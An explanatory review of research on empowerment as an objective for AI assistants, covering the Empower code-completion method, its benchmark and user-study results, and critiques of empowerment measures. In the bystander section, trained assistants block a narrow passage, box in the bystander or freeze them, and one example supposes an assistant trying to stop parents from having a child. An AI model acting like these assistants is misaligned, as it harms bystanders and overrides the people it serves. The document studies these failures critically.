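The original measure of empowerment depends on what a person could do, whether or not they do it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead uses effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between later states and the actions the person tends to take. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with a hiker at the top of a mountain. The hiker could take any of many trails down, so their potential empowerment is high even if they stay there. Their effective empowerment is high only if they walk down different trails on different occasions.

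Myers and colleagues estimate this quantity with neural networks that learn to recognise which later states really followed from an earlier one. One network's input includes the person's action and another's does not. The difference between their scores estimates

log [P(later state | current state, person's action) / P(later state | current state)].

An assistant can learn by trial and error to increase how much a person's actions affect later states. Its reward is an estimate of that influence, measured in bits. If an action doubles the chance of a later state, for example, that counts as 1 bit. The assistant needs no list of goals and doesn't assume that people act rationally, but it must observe what the person does.

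The tests used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook that imitated human players. The table shows the average score in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

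In one game, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. It followed the cook's lead instead of finishing the dish that was closest to done. The results are weaker evidence against inferring a reward than they seem, because the assistant that inferred one did no better than a random assistant in two kitchens and much worse in the third. A stronger version might have done as well as the assistant that didn't infer a reward. The experiments also didn't include real people.

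Myers and colleagues also prove a link to what people want. Over a long enough horizon,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × (the person's average reward),

so high empowerment guarantees a certain average reward. Here e is about 2.72, and β is the reliability of a noisily rational person, as before. The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach every state and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all of them. In a kitchen, that would give the same weight to wanting soup served as to wanting an onion left in a corner.

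### Where Empower stops

Ellis and colleagues apply the idea to code completion with a method called Empower, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It needs only existing programs, without ratings, live users or trial and error. The training procedure cuts each program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of each following token, given the code before it. It keeps the longest stretch of code after the cut for which the product of these probabilities stays above a threshold. The assistant then learns to suggest that stretch.

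Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.40, and the threshold is 0.80. Their product is 0.98 after one token, 0.95 after two, 0.90 after three and 0.36 after four. The example therefore ends after three tokens, and the assistant learns to leave the fourth to the programmer. In the ten-block wall, the six shared blocks are certain and the seventh has a probability of 0.6 or 0.4, so the assistant learns to place six blocks and stop.

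In terms of empowerment, a person has little influence over the later text when they type something predictable. The mutual information between their next token and the later text can't exceed the uncertainty about that token, and the token's negative log probability is a rough estimate of this uncertainty from a single example. When the assistant writes the predictable part, the person reaches a real choice sooner.

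Empower is still imitation learning. The assistant learns to reproduce existing text by ordinary fine-tuning, and the new part is a rule for where each example ends. It also involves some guessing about what the person wants. Once a builder has placed design B's seventh block, the language model can easily predict the other three because it has in effect identified the design. Empower never specifies a goal, but it relies on the language model's predictions of where the work is heading and stops when those become uncertain.

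The rule also ends examples at points where there is no decision to make. If every token had a probability of 0.99, the product of the probabilities would fall below 0.80 at the 23rd token.

### Testing Empower

Ellis and colleagues trained on 4,138 programming contest problems, each with one attempted solution by the language model Gemma-3-27B. The same model then acted as the programmer on 554 problems from another benchmark, accepting or rejecting the assistant's suggestions and adding up to ten tokens of its own each time. These are the results with Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant.

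| Assistant | Problems solved | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Empower | 17.6% | 67.0% |
| Fine-tuned to continue for 10 tokens | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Fine-tuned to continue for 20 tokens | 7.0% | 23.1% |
| Untrained, at most 10 tokens | 6.4% | 64.9% |
| Untrained, any length | 6.4% | 38.3% |

The fine-tuned assistants learned from the same programs by the same method as Empower and differed only in where their training examples ended. This is good evidence that the stopping point matters, and that an assistant can copy experts while avoiding much of the harm of copying them for too long. Empower also solved the most problems with two other assistant models and when a different model simulated the programmer, though its smallest lead, 21.8% to 19.8%, is within the margin of error.

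The size of the gain over fixed-length fine-tuning is less clear. The abstract of the 2025 version gives an average increase of 192% in problems solved, but the increases in the paper's detailed results range from 31% to 191%. Ellis and colleagues left the figure out of the ICML abstract. The assistant had also trained on solutions written by the same model that simulated the programmer it was helping.

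In the human study, 18 people each worked on one of two short Python problems, first alone for up to 25 minutes and then for up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

| | Empower | Untrained model, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for use in practice | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
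| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. People also rated Empower's suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, but that difference was not significant. These figures work out to about 17 accepted suggestions per person from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, but Empower showed each person only about 9,000 characters in total, compared with 27,000. So people seem to have liked Empower mainly because it gave them less to read and reject. Its shorter suggestions may also partly explain the lower deletion figure.

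The study's baseline was a model with no training on contest code, rather than one fine-tuned to a fixed length. Unlike the simulation, the study can't separate the effect of the stopping rule from that of fine-tuning. Contest problems also fully specify what the program must do, so they leave few of the design choices that people might want to keep for themselves. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code is different and leave it to later work.

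The two experiments also used very different thresholds, about 0.80 in the simulation and about 0.06 in the human study. The researchers chose the version with the lower threshold for the human study because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it. At that threshold, the assistant in the four-token example would continue past the token with a probability of 0.40, and the assistant would learn to build all ten blocks of the wall. The study shows that people prefer an assistant that is more selective than an untrained model, but it doesn't show that they want one that stops at every fork.

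### Is unpredictable text the important part?

When a language model can't easily predict a piece of text, Empower leaves it for the programmer to write. This is often right, but a variable name can be hard to predict without mattering to the programmer, and an important choice can be easy to predict. If 95% of past builders wanted design A, the rule would teach the assistant to build A without pausing, and the few people who want B would have to undo its work. According to the ICML summary, the assistant learns from text "it is confident every human would write", so people with unusual aims benefit least from it.

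In code completion this does little harm, because a developer can easily reject a suggestion. The developer can also raise the threshold, which makes suggestions shorter. The wall task gives some idea of where to set it. If saving labour is all that matters, the break-even probability for carrying on without looking was 0.875, so a threshold of 0.80 is nearly right for that task and 0.06 is far too low.

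No threshold helps people who want to do the predictable part themselves. A student learning to write loops, for example, may want to type every one. Empowerment measures whether people influence the result, not whether they do the work, so it addresses only takeovers in which the agent makes their choices.

### Options are not goals

A more basic objection is that people don't care about many of the things they could influence. Suppose someone might want any of four drinks. A machine with a button for each drink gives them 2 bits of empowerment. A machine that serves no drinks but can light up in 1,024 colours gives them 10 bits, so an agent that maximised empowerment would choose the second machine. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this preference can be arbitrarily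 strong. A person must have high empowerment to be able to reach all their possible goals, but high empowerment doesn't guarantee that they can reach any of them.

Checking that a person's actions reveal what they want doesn't help either. If someone rewired the first machine so that each button served the wrong drink, an observer who knew the wiring could still tell from each drink what the person had asked for, but the person would never get it.

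A person's real goals can conflict with keeping their options open. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child, which leaves them fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that maximised the parents' empowerment might try to stop them from having the child. The hovering lander is a milder case of the same problem.

Effective empowerment is a partial reply because it excludes coloured lights that nobody uses, but it would include them if the person played with them while waiting for a drink. Ji and colleagues also argue that someone in an empowered state can adapt to goals that nobody yet knows. They prove this for a finite number of states when the possible rewards don't favour any of them. When states are continuous, however, empowerment can be unlimited while the ability to adapt is close to zero. For example, someone who can place a cursor anywhere within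 one millimetre with perfect precision has infinitely many distinguishable options, but hardly any goal depends on which one they choose. If the possible rewards favour some states, an empowered state may provide no ability to adapt.

These objections apply most directly to agents that maximise empowerment by trial and error. Empower only imitates existing text, so its training doesn't reward it for keeping a program unfinished or filling it with irrelevant options. For the same reason, we can infer little about how well Empower works from the proofs linking empowerment to reward.

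Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose bringing goals back without guessing which one the person has. For each possible goal *g*, the agent estimates C(*g*), the chance that the person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power is then

log₂ Σ C(*g*)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. They suggest setting ζ to 2, which favours reliable options over uncertain ones. Two goals that the person is sure to reach give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0.

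This measure allows for human error. If people are noisily rational with β = 2, and each option is itself a possible goal, the agent would offer them about six options, whereas an agent maximising ordinary empowerment would offer as many as it could. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time, the agent would ask them to confirm once before acting. These results come from calculations on very simple cases, not from tests. The agent also needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue each one, so it can make the same errors as an agent in an assistance game.

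Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground in which the agent starts by weighting all goals equally and gradually gives more weight to those the person seems to have. Du and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their grid experiments. Whenever goal inference had left a block on the true goal, switching to empowerment would have moved it off.

### When helping one person disempowers another

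A coding assistant that changes shared infrastructure to help one developer can make work harder for others. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moves boxes. They trained assistants either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. An assistant disempowers the bystander if it leaves the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant that acts at random would. The table shows how often each type of assistant did this in 100 random layouts.

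| What the assistant can do | Maximises empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants blocked a narrow passage or stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Others left the bystander boxed into a corner because freeing the bystander didn't help the user. Assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander, probably because the bystander's movements got in the user's way. Those that maximised empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander, since their estimate of the user's empowerment assumed that the bystander would move at random.

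Goal inference also puts bystanders at risk, and for the two most capable assistants the risk was much greater than with empowerment. For the other two, the methods did not differ significantly. The rates are measured against a random assistant, which sometimes frees a trapped bystander by accident, so a comparison with no assistant might give lower figures.

One way to try to protect a bystander is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this in 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached their goals less often.

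A plain sum also treats 4 bits for one person and none for the other as equal to 2 bits each. Heitzig and Potham instead combine people's power as

−log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power),

where the sum runs over the people affected and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With ξ at 1, the equal split scores 1 and the unequal one about −0.1. An assistant that followed this rule would give up some of its user's power to protect a bystander who had very little, and its developer would have to decide how much by choosing ξ.
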